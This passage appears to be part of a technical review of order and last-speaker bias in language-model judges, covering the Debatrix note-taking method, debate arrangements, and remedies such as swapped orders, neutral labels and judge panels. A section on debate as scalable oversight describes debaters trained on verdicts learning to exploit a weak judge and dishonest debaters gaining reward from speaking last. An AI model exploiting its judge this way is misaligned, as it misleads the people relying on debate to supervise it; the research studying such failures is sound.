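DeepSeek-V4-Flash had flipped on only 14% of the news summaries in *BayesJudge*. Length may not explain the increase, though. Taste in fiction and insight in medical reviews are hard to judge at any length. The judges also agreed with the experts on only about half of the medical pairs, so many of these comparisons were probably close calls.

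In an exchange, the judge also has to compare turns with one another. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generated pairs of conversations about the same document and put a single flaw into one turn of one conversation, such as the assistant contradicting an earlier answer or no longer following an instruction from the start. A judge got credit only if it identified the better conversation, the flawed turn and the kind of flaw, so it couldn't score well just by favouring a position. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and four rewritten prompts did not close the gap. An operator therefore can't assume that a provider's strongest model is its best judge of conversations.

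Models that read a whole debate at once can also be poor at assessing its parts. Tiwari and colleagues asked their three models to score each speech in a British Parliamentary debate, and only about 70% of the scores came within five points of the human ones. The human scores vary so little that, if they follow a bell curve, giving every speech the average score would come within five points about 94% of the time.

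### Comparing whole conversations

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on recorded conversations of at least 25 minutes between strangers. The participants had answered surveys about how well each conversation went. The researchers paired 91 very successful conversations with 35 unsuccessful ones in every combination, and showed judges each of the 3,185 pairs in both orders. They also had the judges score each conversation separately and counted the one with the higher score as the winner. The table shows accuracy when the judges read transcripts, using the best prompt for each model.

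| Judge | Comparing two conversations | Scoring each one alone |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 50.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 55.0% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 80.0% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.0% | 90.3% |

Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 picked the first conversation about 90% of the time. A judge that does this can give consistent verdicts on at most 20% of the pairs, which limits its accuracy to 60%. Qwen2.5 could evidently tell good conversations from bad ones, since it did very well when it scored them separately. But separate scoring made Qwen3-Omni less accurate, so it isn't always better. On pairs with smaller differences in success, no judge reached 70% accuracy with either method, and choosing the longer transcript was right 61.3% of the time.

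Splitting the material into pieces didn't remove the bias either. For audio, the researchers had the judges compare short stretches of the two conversations, and the overall winner was the conversation that won more stretches. Phi-4 still scored 50.0%. If a judge favours the first position in every stretch, a majority vote over the stretches keeps the bias.

Other judges show much smaller effects. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares multi-turn spoken dialogues, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the response in the first position by 4.74%.

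Position can also matter within a single conversation. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) took 100 harmless dialogues of three to ten turns and had GPT-4o rewrite one turn as unsafe, repeating this for every turn. They then measured how far a judge's safety score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from its score for the original dialogue. With Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell by 0.457 at the severity level that affected it least, but the fall differed by an average of 0.31 depending on whether the first or last turn was unsafe. For Qwen2-Audio, the difference was 0.03 with transcripts alone and 0.29 with transcripts and audio. These averages ignore direction, so they don't show whether early or late unsafe turns lowered scores more. Ivry and Watanabe suggest scoring turns locally when stable scores matter.

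A debate judge could score each speech entirely on its own, as the models in *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) score single speeches, but it then couldn't tell whether a rebuttal answered what the other side had said. Debatrix keeps some of that context by giving the judge notes on the earlier speeches.

### The Debatrix procedure

For a four-team debate, Debatrix works as follows:

1. The model receives the motion and the first speech and writes a note on it.
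2. For each later speech, the model receives the full speech and its notes on all the earlier ones, then writes a new note. It no longer has the earlier speeches themselves.
3. The model does all of this separately for four dimensions: argument, sources, language and clash. Clash means how the teams deal with each other's points.
4. After the last speech, the model receives all eight notes on one dimension and compares the teams. It repeats this for the other three dimensions.
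5. Another call merges the four comparisons, with equal weights, into an overall assessment.
6. A final call turns the assessment into the name of a winner.

This takes 38 calls to the model: 32 for the notes, four for the comparisons, one for the merger and one for the verdict. The full design can also look up relevant passages from earlier speeches, but Liang and colleagues left this out of their experiments to keep the prompts short.

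In Ada and Ben's debate, the model's note on Ben's closing speech can record that he answered Ada's point about the car park behind the church. No later note can record a reply from Ada, because she has no turn left. The notes also reach the comparison step in speaking order, so the note on Ben's closing speech comes last. His unanswered rebuttal and the position of that note could therefore still favour him.

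In the four-team debates, each note was about a sixth as long as its speech, so the comparison step covers about 2,500 tokens instead of 15,100. This puts the opening speeches much closer to the verdict, which could reduce a preference for late text.

A note can also carry an early opinion into the verdict. In a two-sided debate about whether God's existence is impossible, the model wrote in its note on the first speech that the argument lacked clarity and needed more explanation and examples. The final comparison repeated this almost word for word, although the debater had spoken again since. The voters also preferred the opponent, so the criticism may have been fair. *AMEL* (2026), which studies how earlier messages in a conversation shift a model's later judgments, recommends judging items in isolation. Debatrix can't follow that advice completely, because the model needs the earlier notes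 to recognise a rebuttal.

### The cost in tokens

Suppose a debate has *N* speeches of *x* tokens each, and each note has *y* tokens. A judge that reads the whole debate at once reads *Nx* tokens. Debatrix reads the same speeches, plus one earlier note with the second speech, two with the third, and so on, and then all *N* notes for the comparison. The notes therefore add *y* × *N*(*N* + 1) / 2 tokens for each dimension.

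If each of the eight speeches is *x* tokens long and its notes are a sixth as long, the notes add 6*x* input tokens to the original 8*x*. Judging one dimension therefore takes 1.75 times as many input tokens as a direct reading. Judging four takes seven times as many, or about 106,000 tokens instead of 15,100. The model also writes about 10,000 tokens of notes, which Liang and colleagues leave out of their estimate.

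They point out that Debatrix on GPT-3.5 was still cheaper than a direct reading by GPT-4, which cost 20 times as much per token at the time. An operator who would use the same model either way doesn't get that saving and pays about seven times as much for input as with a direct reading.

### Accuracy on four-team and two-sided debates

Liang and colleagues tested versions of the method with some parts missing. GPT-4 judged the debates in the first row of the table, and GPT-3.5 judged those in the other rows. They ran each version three times on each of the 22 debates.

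| Version | What the model reads | Dimensions | Verdicts finished | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | Whole debate | Together | 66 | 23 | 34.85% |
| Without separate dimensions | One speech and earlier notes | Together | 66 | 20 | 30.30% |
| Without reading speech by speech | Whole debate | Separate | 24 | 8 | 12.12% |
| Without reuse of notes | One speech and earlier speeches in full | Separate | 44 | 24 | 36.36% |
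| Debatrix | One speech and earlier notes | Separate | 66 | 34 | 51.52% |

An unfinished verdict counts as wrong, which may make reusing notes look more useful than it is. The version that doesn't reuse notes was right in 24 of its 44 finished verdicts, or 55%, compared with 52% for Debatrix. Most of the difference in overall accuracy therefore comes from GPT-3.5's input limit. A current model with room for the whole debate would gain much less from the notes in this respect.

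Separating the dimensions raised the number of correct verdicts from 20 to 34. In Liang and colleagues' test, the probability of a difference this large without a real effect was 0.009. For Debatrix's lead over GPT-4, it was 0.052. Both figures make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the test counts repeated runs as separate debates.

Debatrix's accuracy is also not far above the 43% that random picks would average, and luck could easily explain the difference.

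The two-sided debates allow a cleaner comparison, because GPT-3.5 could read them in full. The 100 debates average about 4,300 tokens and come from the website DebateArt, whose users voted on the winners. Since ties are possible, Liang and colleagues measured error instead of accuracy. They scored a Pro win as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a Con win as 1, then calculated the root mean square difference between the model's verdicts and the voters' results. The table shows this error multiplied by 100, for winners that the model named directly.

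| Version | Error |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct reading | 51.16 |
| GPT-4, direct reading | 46.55 |
| GPT-3.5, without separate dimensions | 48.71 |
| GPT-3.5, without reading speech by speech | 45.01 |
| GPT-3.5, without reuse of notes | 44.03 |
| Debatrix | 41.75 |

The errors are large. The voters' results include seven ties, so a judge that called every debate a tie would have an error of 48.2, lower than GPT-3.5's when it read the debates directly. Debatrix did clearly better than that. Its lead over GPT-4 was less certain. The lead shrank from 4.8 points to 2.6 when the debater with the higher score was counted as the winner, and chance could explain the smaller difference.

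Both parts of the method reduced GPT-3.5's error here, by about six points when it judged the dimensions separately and by two and a half when it only took notes speech by speech. Liang and colleagues also found that GPT-4 with separate dimensions was hardly better than GPT-3.5 with the same procedure at judging who had the better arguments, while Debatrix on GPT-3.5 beat both. So on short debates the method mattered more than the model. These figures measure agreement with voters and don't show how often each version favoured the last speaker.

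### Whether reading speech by speech removes the bias

| Verdicts on the four-team debates | OG | OO | CG | CO | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from the real winners | 12 | 30 | 13.5 | 10.5 | |
| Debatrix | 13 | 21 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| Without reuse of notes | 17 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 22 |

Debatrix gave Closing Opposition, the team that speaks last, 17 verdicts, compared with the 10.5 expected from the real results. That is a last-speaker preference of about 10 percentage points, which could be due to chance with so few debates. GPT-4's preference was 69 points.

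These results don't show whether the notes caused this difference, because neither model properly judged the debates both with and without them. Liang and colleagues didn't run Debatrix on GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 finished only 9 of its 66 attempts at a direct reading.

Liu and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to think the method mattered. When GPT-3.5 read whole two-sided debates, it preferred the last speaker by 14 points, compared with 5 for GPT-4. If GPT-3.5 had a similar tendency in the four-team debates, replacing GPT-4 with it wouldn't have removed the preference by itself. But the debates in Liu and colleagues' experiment were about a seventh as long and had two sides rather than four, so GPT-3.5 may have behaved differently here.

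Poor judgment could also have produced the even spread, since a judge that guesses has no last-speaker preference. Random picks would give each team 16.5 verdicts on average, and counts of 13, 21, 15 and 17 are well within the range of chance. A judge that ignored the debates but named each team as often as Debatrix did would have been right about 30 times out of 66. Debatrix was right 34 times.

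The version that did not reuse notes gave CO only 6 of its 44 finished verdicts, so a judge can avoid favouring the last team even when it has the earlier speeches in full. The 22 missing verdicts weaken this evidence because they probably come from the longest debates, which exceed the token limit first, and a preference for late text might be strongest there.

The version without separate dimensions would be the most informative, because it differs from GPT-4's direct reading only in the model and the use of notes. Liang and colleagues report its accuracy but not which teams it chose. It was right 20 times, and a judge that always named CO would have been right 18 times, so it may have been almost as biased as GPT-4 or may have spread its errors over all four teams.

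An operator can settle the question for a current model by running the released transcripts in four ways:

| | All dimensions together | Each dimension separately |
|---|---|---|
| Whole debate at once | Direct reading | Four direct readings, then a merger |
| One speech at a time | One set of notes | Four sets of notes, then a merger |

All four cells use the same model, so a difference in CO's share between the rows comes from how the model reads. The operator should check accuracy too, because a fall in CO's share is no improvement if the verdicts become random.

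The operator can also run a further test by giving the same notes to the comparison step in a different order, for example with CO's first. Each note's heading gives the speech's number and speaker, so the model can still tell who replied to whom. If CO's share falls, the model was favouring late text. If it stays the same, the preference more likely comes from the notes' content, such as rebuttals that nobody answered.

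Debatrix can run on models other than GPT-3.5. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) used it with GPT-4o-mini to evaluate each debate three times, and also had three experienced debate judges vote on the results.

### How well models rank early and late arguments

To write useful notes, a model has to work out which arguments survived the replies. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. The models received the arguments from 19 debates as numbered lists in their original order, and ranked the arguments by strength. The lists didn't show which arguments attacked or supported each other.

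The reference ranking came from QuAD, a formula that does use those links. Every argument starts with a weight of 0.5. Attacks lower the weight and support raises it, and a strong attack counts for more than a weak one. The researchers then divided each debate into quarters and calculated the correlation between the models' rankings and QuAD's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

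| Prompt | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.18 | 0.31 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| Three example debates | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Three examples with step-by-step reasoning | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

The models did worst on the earliest arguments with every prompt except the first, perhaps because those arguments have the most replies to keep track of. The correlations measure only how well the models ordered the arguments within each quarter, so they don't show whether the models ranked late arguments too high.

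The three examples in the last row included an analysis of which arguments attacked or supported which. They raised the correlation in every quarter and helped the models identify these links. The models' F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and false links, rose from 0.31 with step-by-step reasoning alone to 0.71 with the examples. An operator using Debatrix could add such examples to the prompt for the notes and have the model list the earlier points that each speech answers.

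DeepSeek R1 did worse on these debates than all four general-purpose models, even though it was trained to reason at length, and it often broke the required output format. Long debates were also harder to judge. On the jury deliberations from the play *Twelve Angry Men*, the best prompt reached a correlation of 0.43 for an act with 11 arguments, but only 0.33 for an act with 39 and 0.28 for an act with 33.

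Shuffling the arguments made the rankings worse. Sanayei and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B the same debates with the arguments in random order but the links between them intact, and with the best prompt its correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34. The model evidently uses the natural order to work out who is replying to whom, so an operator who shuffles an exchange to avoid order effects also removes information the judge needs.

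A judge could agree closely with QuAD and still treat the last speaker unfairly. In QuAD, an argument that nobody attacks keeps at least its starting weight, even if the other side had no chance to respond. A judge that matched the formula perfectly would still give Ben full credit for his closing point about the car park.

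## Arranging debates so that neither side gains from its turn

An operator who uses language models to generate a debate, rather than judging an existing one, can also choose the order of the speeches. If both debaters write each round at the same time, neither can answer the other's final speech. The operator can then swap the two speeches in each round to balance which side appears first. Dropping the rebuttals takes less computation and seldom changed the verdict in one set of experiments, but the judge in those experiments could check the answers itself.

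### Debate as a way to supervise AI

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is correct. The central idea, as Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so an opponent can expose a false answer even when the judge doesn't know the correct one.

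Debate relies on each side to refute the other's lies, but nobody can refute a lie in the final speech. The problem is more serious when developers train the debaters on the verdicts, as in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Training reinforces whatever the winner did, including anything that worked only because the opponent had no turn left. Carro and colleagues (2026) mention an experiment in which training against a weaker judge improved accuracy on mathematics problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

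Suppose a judge would choose the honest debater 70% of the time if order had no effect, and that speaking last adds 1 to a debater's log-odds of winning while speaking first subtracts 1. The honest debater then wins 86% of debates when it speaks last but only 46% when it speaks first, so the dishonest debater earns the reward more often in debates where it speaks last. Yet if the honest debater speaks first half the time, the judge's average accuracy falls only from 70% to 66%.

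### Five arrangements

Suppose Ada and Ben are now two models debating the high street. The operator can arrange their speeches in five ways.

| Arrangement | Speaking order | Presentation order | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| They speak in turn, and Ada always opens | Ben always has the last word | Ben's speech always comes last | None |
| They speak in turn, and the opener alternates from debate to debate | Balanced over many debates | Balanced over many debates | None |
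| They write each round at the same time | Neither has the last word | One side still comes last on the page | None |
| They write at the same time, and the judge also sees a copy with the speeches in each round exchanged | Neither has the last word | Balanced for every debate | A second verdict |
| They speak in turn, then hold a new debate with Ben opening | Balanced over the two debates | Balanced over the two debates | A second debate and verdict |

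None of these arrangements balances the names of the sides or their order in the question, so the operator has to vary those separately.

Alternating the opener within a debate evens out the speakers' average places but can still favour one side. If Ada opens the first round and Ben the second, their speeches have the same average place, but Ada speaks both first and last. When panels of judge models discussed a debate, Carro and colleagues similarly reversed the order of the models' comments between the first round and the second. With three models, the first one's comments are in places 1 and 6, and the third one's are in places 3 and 4. Both average 3.5, but a reader who favours the beginning and end of a text would favour the first model twice. The researchers therefore also assigned the models' places at random.

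Having debaters write at the same time is fairer than having them take turns, but it leaves more claims unanswered. When two debaters take turns for three rounds, only the last of the six speeches gets no reply. When they write simultaneously, both speeches in the final round get no reply.

The prompts in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues) tell debaters to look for flaws in the opponent's argument in the second round and to answer the opponent's criticisms in the third. If the debaters comply, each side can answer the other's main attack. But the prompts also promise credit for new arguments, so a debater may still save one for the end. An operator could ban new arguments in the final round, as WUDC does for its last speaker.

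Another option is to let the judge decide when the debate ends, as in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where the AI debaters also wrote their first round simultaneously. A debater that doesn't know which speech will be its last can't save an attack for it. However, the judge may stop just after a speech that sounds convincing, which would again give the last speaker an advantage.

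Exchanging the speeches and judging the debate again takes far fewer model calls than holding a new debate. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiments, the debater wrote four versions of each speech and then picked the most persuasive, which took five calls per speech. A debate with six speeches and one verdict therefore took 31 calls. A second verdict on an exchanged copy would bring the total to 32, and a second debate would bring it to 62.

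A changed verdict on an exchanged copy is also easier to interpret than one on a new debate, where the arguments differ too.

### The 2024 experiments

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues found position bias in their judges and recommended judging every debate twice, with the answers and arguments swapped the second time. Kenton and colleagues report that the correct answer always came first in their single-order tests, which inflates the score of a judge that favours the first answer.

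Kenton and colleagues placed the correct answer at random instead. They used 128 questions from each of nine collections. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and the four judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. To test both orders, they generated a new debate with the answers reversed. This made no significant difference to average accuracy and slightly reduced its variance.

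They also recorded the average position of the judge's chosen answer, where 1 is the first answer, 2 is the second and 1.5 means no overall preference. This average often differed from 1.5, and it differed more in debates than when judges answered directly or questioned a single model arguing for one answer. Using both orders reduced the variance of this average but did not change the average itself.

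Exchanging the answers keeps either side from gaining overall, but it doesn't change the average place, which measures the judge's habit. The judge in the example chooses the last speaker in 70% of its verdicts, so its average is 1.7. If it judges every question in both orders, it still chooses the last speaker 70% of the time, but each answer has the advantage once.

The variance falls because there are twice as many verdicts and because the correct answer now comes first exactly half the time, rather than about half the time by chance. For the example judge and 128 equally difficult questions, the standard error of its accuracy falls from 4.2 percentage points to 2.7. Judging 256 different questions once each, in random order, would lower it almost as much, to 3.0.

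Kenton and colleagues concluded that placing the answers at random is enough. This is true for estimating average accuracy, but the winner of a single debate still depends partly on which side the random placement favoured. Random placement also does not stop a debater in training from learning to argue one way when it goes first and another when it goes last.

Their measure also combines several kinds of position. A debater named Alice always defended answer 1 and came first, while Bob defended answer 2 and came second. A preference for Bob could therefore come from his name, the number of his answer or the fact that he came second.

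### Speaking in turn and simultaneously

Kenton and colleagues also compared the two ways of taking turns. The judges' accuracy did not differ significantly when Bob could answer Alice's final argument, so the researchers considered his possible advantage unimportant.

But average accuracy can hide such an advantage. The example judge gives the last speaker 70% of its verdicts, but it is only about four points less accurate than an unbiased judge. Five of the nine collections were text questions that gave the debaters no extra information. These five had 640 questions in total, so the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 2.6 points, and the test would often miss a bias of this size. Comparing how often Bob won in each kind of debate would be more informative.

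*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro et al., 2025) found that speaking in turn did favour the second debater. The two findings are compatible, because a judge can favour the second debater without becoming much less accurate. Carro and colleagues used simultaneous debates in their 2026 study to avoid this advantage.

The judges in Kenton and colleagues' experiments are old models, so their results don't show how strongly a current judge favours either position. The 2026 study allows a rough upper limit on how often a newer judge changes its verdict when the order is swapped (its flip rate). Its judges saw debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 in both orders. When a judge changes its verdict, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong, so the flip rate can be at most twice the error rate. GPT-5.2 was right 90.4% of the time when the researchers gave it no prior beliefs, so its flip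 rate was at most about 19%. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 79% of the time, so its limit is 42%.

Under the same conditions, the small model Gemma-3-4B was right 72.3% of the time before it read the debates and 47.5% afterwards. A judge that always chose the same position would have scored 50%. Gemma may therefore have chosen mostly by position, or the wrong side may often have been more persuasive.

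### Accuracy when the correct side speaks first or second

An operator can detect an order effect by comparing the judge's accuracy when the correct side spoke first with its accuracy when that side spoke second. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using claims about COVID-19 and the climate. Two copies of GPT-4o took turns over three rounds, and the judge could question them after each. Whether the correct side spoke first affected GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge more than Qwen2.5-7B's.

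This was not visible in the two judges' overall accuracy. On the COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o was right in 69.8% of debates and Qwen2.5-7B in 70.7%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

If the correct side speaks first in half the debates, the share of debates in which the judge chooses the second speaker is 50% plus half the gap between the two accuracies. For the example judge, it is 50% + (86% − 46%) / 2 = 70%. This alone doesn't prove a bias, because the second speaker may have argued better. With wins and losses from both speaking orders, the operator can also fit the order term used for pairs of answers.

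Which side speaks first matters when most of the claims are true. Of the climate claims, 146 were true and 37 were false. If the side defending the claim always spoke first, the correct side would speak first in 80% of the debates. The example judge would then score 54%, compared with 78% if the other side always spoke first. The detective debates with human judges had a similar weakness.

### Dropping the rebuttals

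If rebuttals give the last speaker an advantage, an operator might leave them out. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested short debates on programming problems and on visual puzzles that require finding the rule behind a pattern. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, read it and agreed or disagreed. In the full version, both then wrote two rounds of speeches, simultaneously within each round. In the short version, a weaker judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening.

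The researchers compared debate with a version in which the proposer defended its solution with no critic. They measured macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions. They also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had checked the solutions for themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from full debate, in points | Judge checked, full debate | Judge checked, opening only |
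|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 53% | 25% |

(With a simpler prompt, the first gain was 7.3 points.)

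Debate helped the first three judges, which gave the same verdict in the full and short versions 94% to 99% of the time. The short version, which consists of a solution, an opening and a verdict, also takes much less compute because it leaves out the full version's four other speeches.

The short version still gives one side the last word, because the critic objects after reading the solution and the proposer can't answer. The comparison therefore shows whether letting the proposer reply changes the judge's verdict, and with these judges it rarely did. This is some evidence that a judge that checks claims for itself gives little extra weight to an unanswered objection.

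The agreement rate probably makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because the critic could agree with the proposer, leaving no objection to answer. If the critic objected to a third of the solutions and all the changed verdicts came from those debates, a change in 6% of all verdicts would be a change in 18% of the disputed ones.

The operator can remove the last word completely by having each side write one opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge then compares two texts that don't reply to each other, so the operator can use the swap test and the other methods for pairs of answers. Kenton and colleagues tested this format by cutting their simultaneous debates from three rounds to one, and found no significant effect on accuracy.

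### When the judge can't check the claims

Rebuttals matter more when the judge has to rely on what the debaters say. A judge can test a program on an example or apply a proposed rule to a puzzle, but it can't learn from a transcript when the car park behind the church closes. If Ben says it shuts at six, the judge needs Ada to say whether that is true and whether the town could keep it open later. Without rebuttals, a false claim may decide the debate unchallenged.

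Verifying a quotation may not be enough to settle a debate. In one of Kenton and colleagues' debates, the question was whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. Both debaters quoted the same sentence, which says that the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct, but they drew opposite conclusions from it. A program can confirm that the sentence appears in the source, but not which conclusion follows. In a rebuttal, a debater can point out that the cystic duct is only one of the two ducts that join to form the common bile duct.

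Debate didn't improve the macro-F1 of two judges in Elasky and colleagues' study, with or without the later speeches. In full debates, these judges often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it, and without the later speeches they checked it only about half as often. The extra checking in full debates didn't help them, but an operator who plans to drop the rebuttals should still first find out whether the judge examines the critic's claims.

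Rebuttals may contain useful arguments even when they don't help the judge. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the winner's argument. A better judge might have used those rebuttals.

Training the debaters may also make rebuttals more useful. Neither study did this, and both include the caveat that their results may not apply to training. Debaters trained on the judge's verdicts might become better at exposing false claims, which they can't practise if they only write openings. They might also become better at making objections that merely sound convincing, and the judge would then need the other side's reply even more.

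When the judge can't check the claims, the safer choice is to keep at least one round of replies, have both sides write their replies at the same time, and show the judge the debate in both orders. The final speeches still go unanswered, but each side has one.

Jiang and colleagues propose letting the debating models change their minds instead of making them compete. Each model reads the other's previous argument, looks for the point on which their disagreement depends, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other one. Weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. If the models agree, the judge doesn't have to choose between opposing speeches, so its preference for one position matters less. But the models may agree on the wrong answer, and the method relies on both trying to find the right one.

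## Changing the prompt, the panel or the training of the judge

An operator can also leave the texts as they are and change the judge. Rewording the prompt is the cheapest option, followed by adding judges, training the judge and altering how the model processes text. New wording has unpredictable effects, and a panel keeps any bias that its members share. Training reduces position bias, but much of it remains. Altering the model's attention can remove the bias completely, but this only suits texts that don't reply to one another. Nearly all the evidence comes from pairs of answers, so it is weak evidence about preference for the last speaker in a debate.

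### Telling the judge to ignore the order

Adding a sentence to the prompt that tells the judge not to let the order of the answers influence its evaluation can backfire, though *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends it. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* (Padolsey, 2025) reports tests by the Collective Intelligence Project, an AI governance non-profit. When the options were called (A) and (B), telling the models to avoid position biases increased their preference for the second option by more than five percentage points. In one setup that had been more balanced, option A won only 26.6% of the time with such an instruction. The same instruction had different effects when the options had other names.

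The instruction doesn't specify which position the model favours or how strongly, so even a model that responds to it may overcorrect or correct in the wrong direction.

Lukassen and colleagues included the instruction in every prompt, and all eight of their typed decision models still had a position bias. Because they never tested the models without it, their results don't show whether it reduced the bias. The ordinary LLM judges from 2026 received the same instruction and hardly reacted to order, but they might have done the same without it. In the Polish criminal cases, too, no change to the general instructions removed the order effect. An operator considering such an instruction should run the swap test with and without it.

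### Neutral names for the answers

Padolsey also gave models two equally good options labelled "Response A" and "Response B". Across eight models, "Response B" won about 61% of the time, 11 points above an even split. Abstract labels such as "ID_123" reduced this preference by four to seven points, or roughly half.

Neutral names can remove only the bias that comes from names. They are the only remedy in this group with related evidence on last-speaker preference. In Liu and colleagues' two-sided debates, changing the names hardly affected that preference, though none of the names was as abstract as "ID_123".

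### Asking for reasons first

A judge that writes its analysis before its verdict can draw on a comparison of both answers when it decides, whereas an explanation written after the verdict can't affect it.

In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) tried both forms with a small open model they had trained as a judge. With scores first, swapping the answers changed about 27% of its verdicts. The change favoured the first position in 20% of all pairs and the second in 7%. With the explanation first, 26% changed, 15% in favour of the first position and 11% in favour of the second. Putting the explanation first made the bias much less one-sided, which helps when the operator compares win rates over many questions, but the order of the answers still decided almost as many individual verdicts.

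A more detailed prompt can work better with some judges. Soumik (2026), in a second paper titled *Judging the Judges*, had five models compare 400 pairs from MT-Bench in both orders and counted disagreements between the orders as ties. Claude Sonnet 4's ties fell from 32.8% of pairs with a minimal prompt to 12.5% with a prompt that asked for a step-by-step analysis and scores on five criteria. The judge declared some of these ties itself, but most of the drop probably comes from fewer disagreements between the orders. Its agreement with people also rose, from 58.8% to 69.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gained nothing from the longer prompt.

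Soumik calls position bias negligible in all five models, based on pairs of identical answers where the judge could declare a tie. Recognising two copies of the same text is much easier than comparing two different answers of similar quality, so the test probably understates the bias.

The evidence on analysis is even weaker for debates. Liu and colleagues' pilot with GPT-3.5 did not show whether the analysis removed a label bias or added another.

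### Why a panel keeps a shared bias

A majority vote cancels errors that vary from judge to judge, but it can make position bias worse if all the judges favor the same position.

Zhang and colleagues tested three judges from three different companies on news summaries, but all three favoured the second position. For two equally good summaries, the paper's estimates imply that DeepSeek-V4-Flash picks the second one 55% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 76% and Claude Haiku 4.5 99%. If the three vote independently, the majority picks the second summary 89% of the time. The three judges average 77%, so the panel is more biased than its typical member.

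Real votes are not fully independent either. Lukassen and colleagues estimated how likely each prompt was to flip a verdict, across all the biases they tested. The estimates for typed decision models and for ordinary LLM judges correlated at 0.95. An operator who adds a different kind of judge may therefore get the same errors.

The operator can make a panel fairer by showing each answer first to half of the judges. A position bias that the judges share then helps both answers. If the judges' biases differ in strength, the operator should assign the orders at random or have every judge read the answers in both orders. Methods that combine the verdicts without accounting for order performed worse when Cai and colleagues added artificial judges to the panel.

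Choosing judges with opposite biases might also work, but a judge's bias can change with the material, as Claude Haiku 4.5's did, so the biases could fail to cancel out on a new task.

### Discussion among judges, and a meta-judge

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of combining judges. In the first, a judge model scored a pair of answers, and a critic whose prompt encouraged it to disagree challenged the judgment. The judge could then keep or revise its scores, and the exchange lasted three rounds. In the second, a *meta-judge* read independent judgments from several models, in shuffled order, and gave its own verdict.

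The table shows how often the verdict on 480 pairs from MT-Bench stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. The critic is a second copy of the judge, and the meta-judge reads judgments from four models.

| Model | Judging alone | After one round with a critic | After three rounds | As meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.4% | 77.3% | 72.7% | 83.3% |
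| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% | 82.5% |

Every pairing of judge and critic was less consistent after the first round than the judge alone, and none recovered the lost consistency in later rounds. A stronger critic didn't prevent the drop. The consistency of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 77.2% to 59.4% when DeepSeek-V3 was its critic.

Ma and colleagues describe this as amplified bias, but part of it may be noise. A critic that looks for reasons to disagree can change a verdict in either order, and the consistency rate doesn't subtract the changes that would occur from repeating the judgment in the same order. The result for the operator is much the same, since the final verdict depends more on how the discussion happened to go.

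The meta-judge did somewhat better than a single judge. On a second set of 439 pairs, GPT-4o-mini's consistency rose from 79.3% to 85.4% and DeepSeek-V3's from 80.9% to 85.9%, while Llama's didn't change. Pools of two judges tended to lower consistency. A verdict from a four-judge pool takes five model calls, and at least 14% of the verdicts still changed with the order. Judging each pair in both orders takes two calls and shows which verdicts change.

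### Training on pairs in both orders

A developer can train the judge to ignore position by showing it each pair of answers in both orders, with the same correct verdict. Zhu and colleagues did this for JudgeLM, which learns from judgments written by GPT-4. They copied each training example with the answers swapped, then swapped the scores and the references to each answer in GPT-4's judgment to match.

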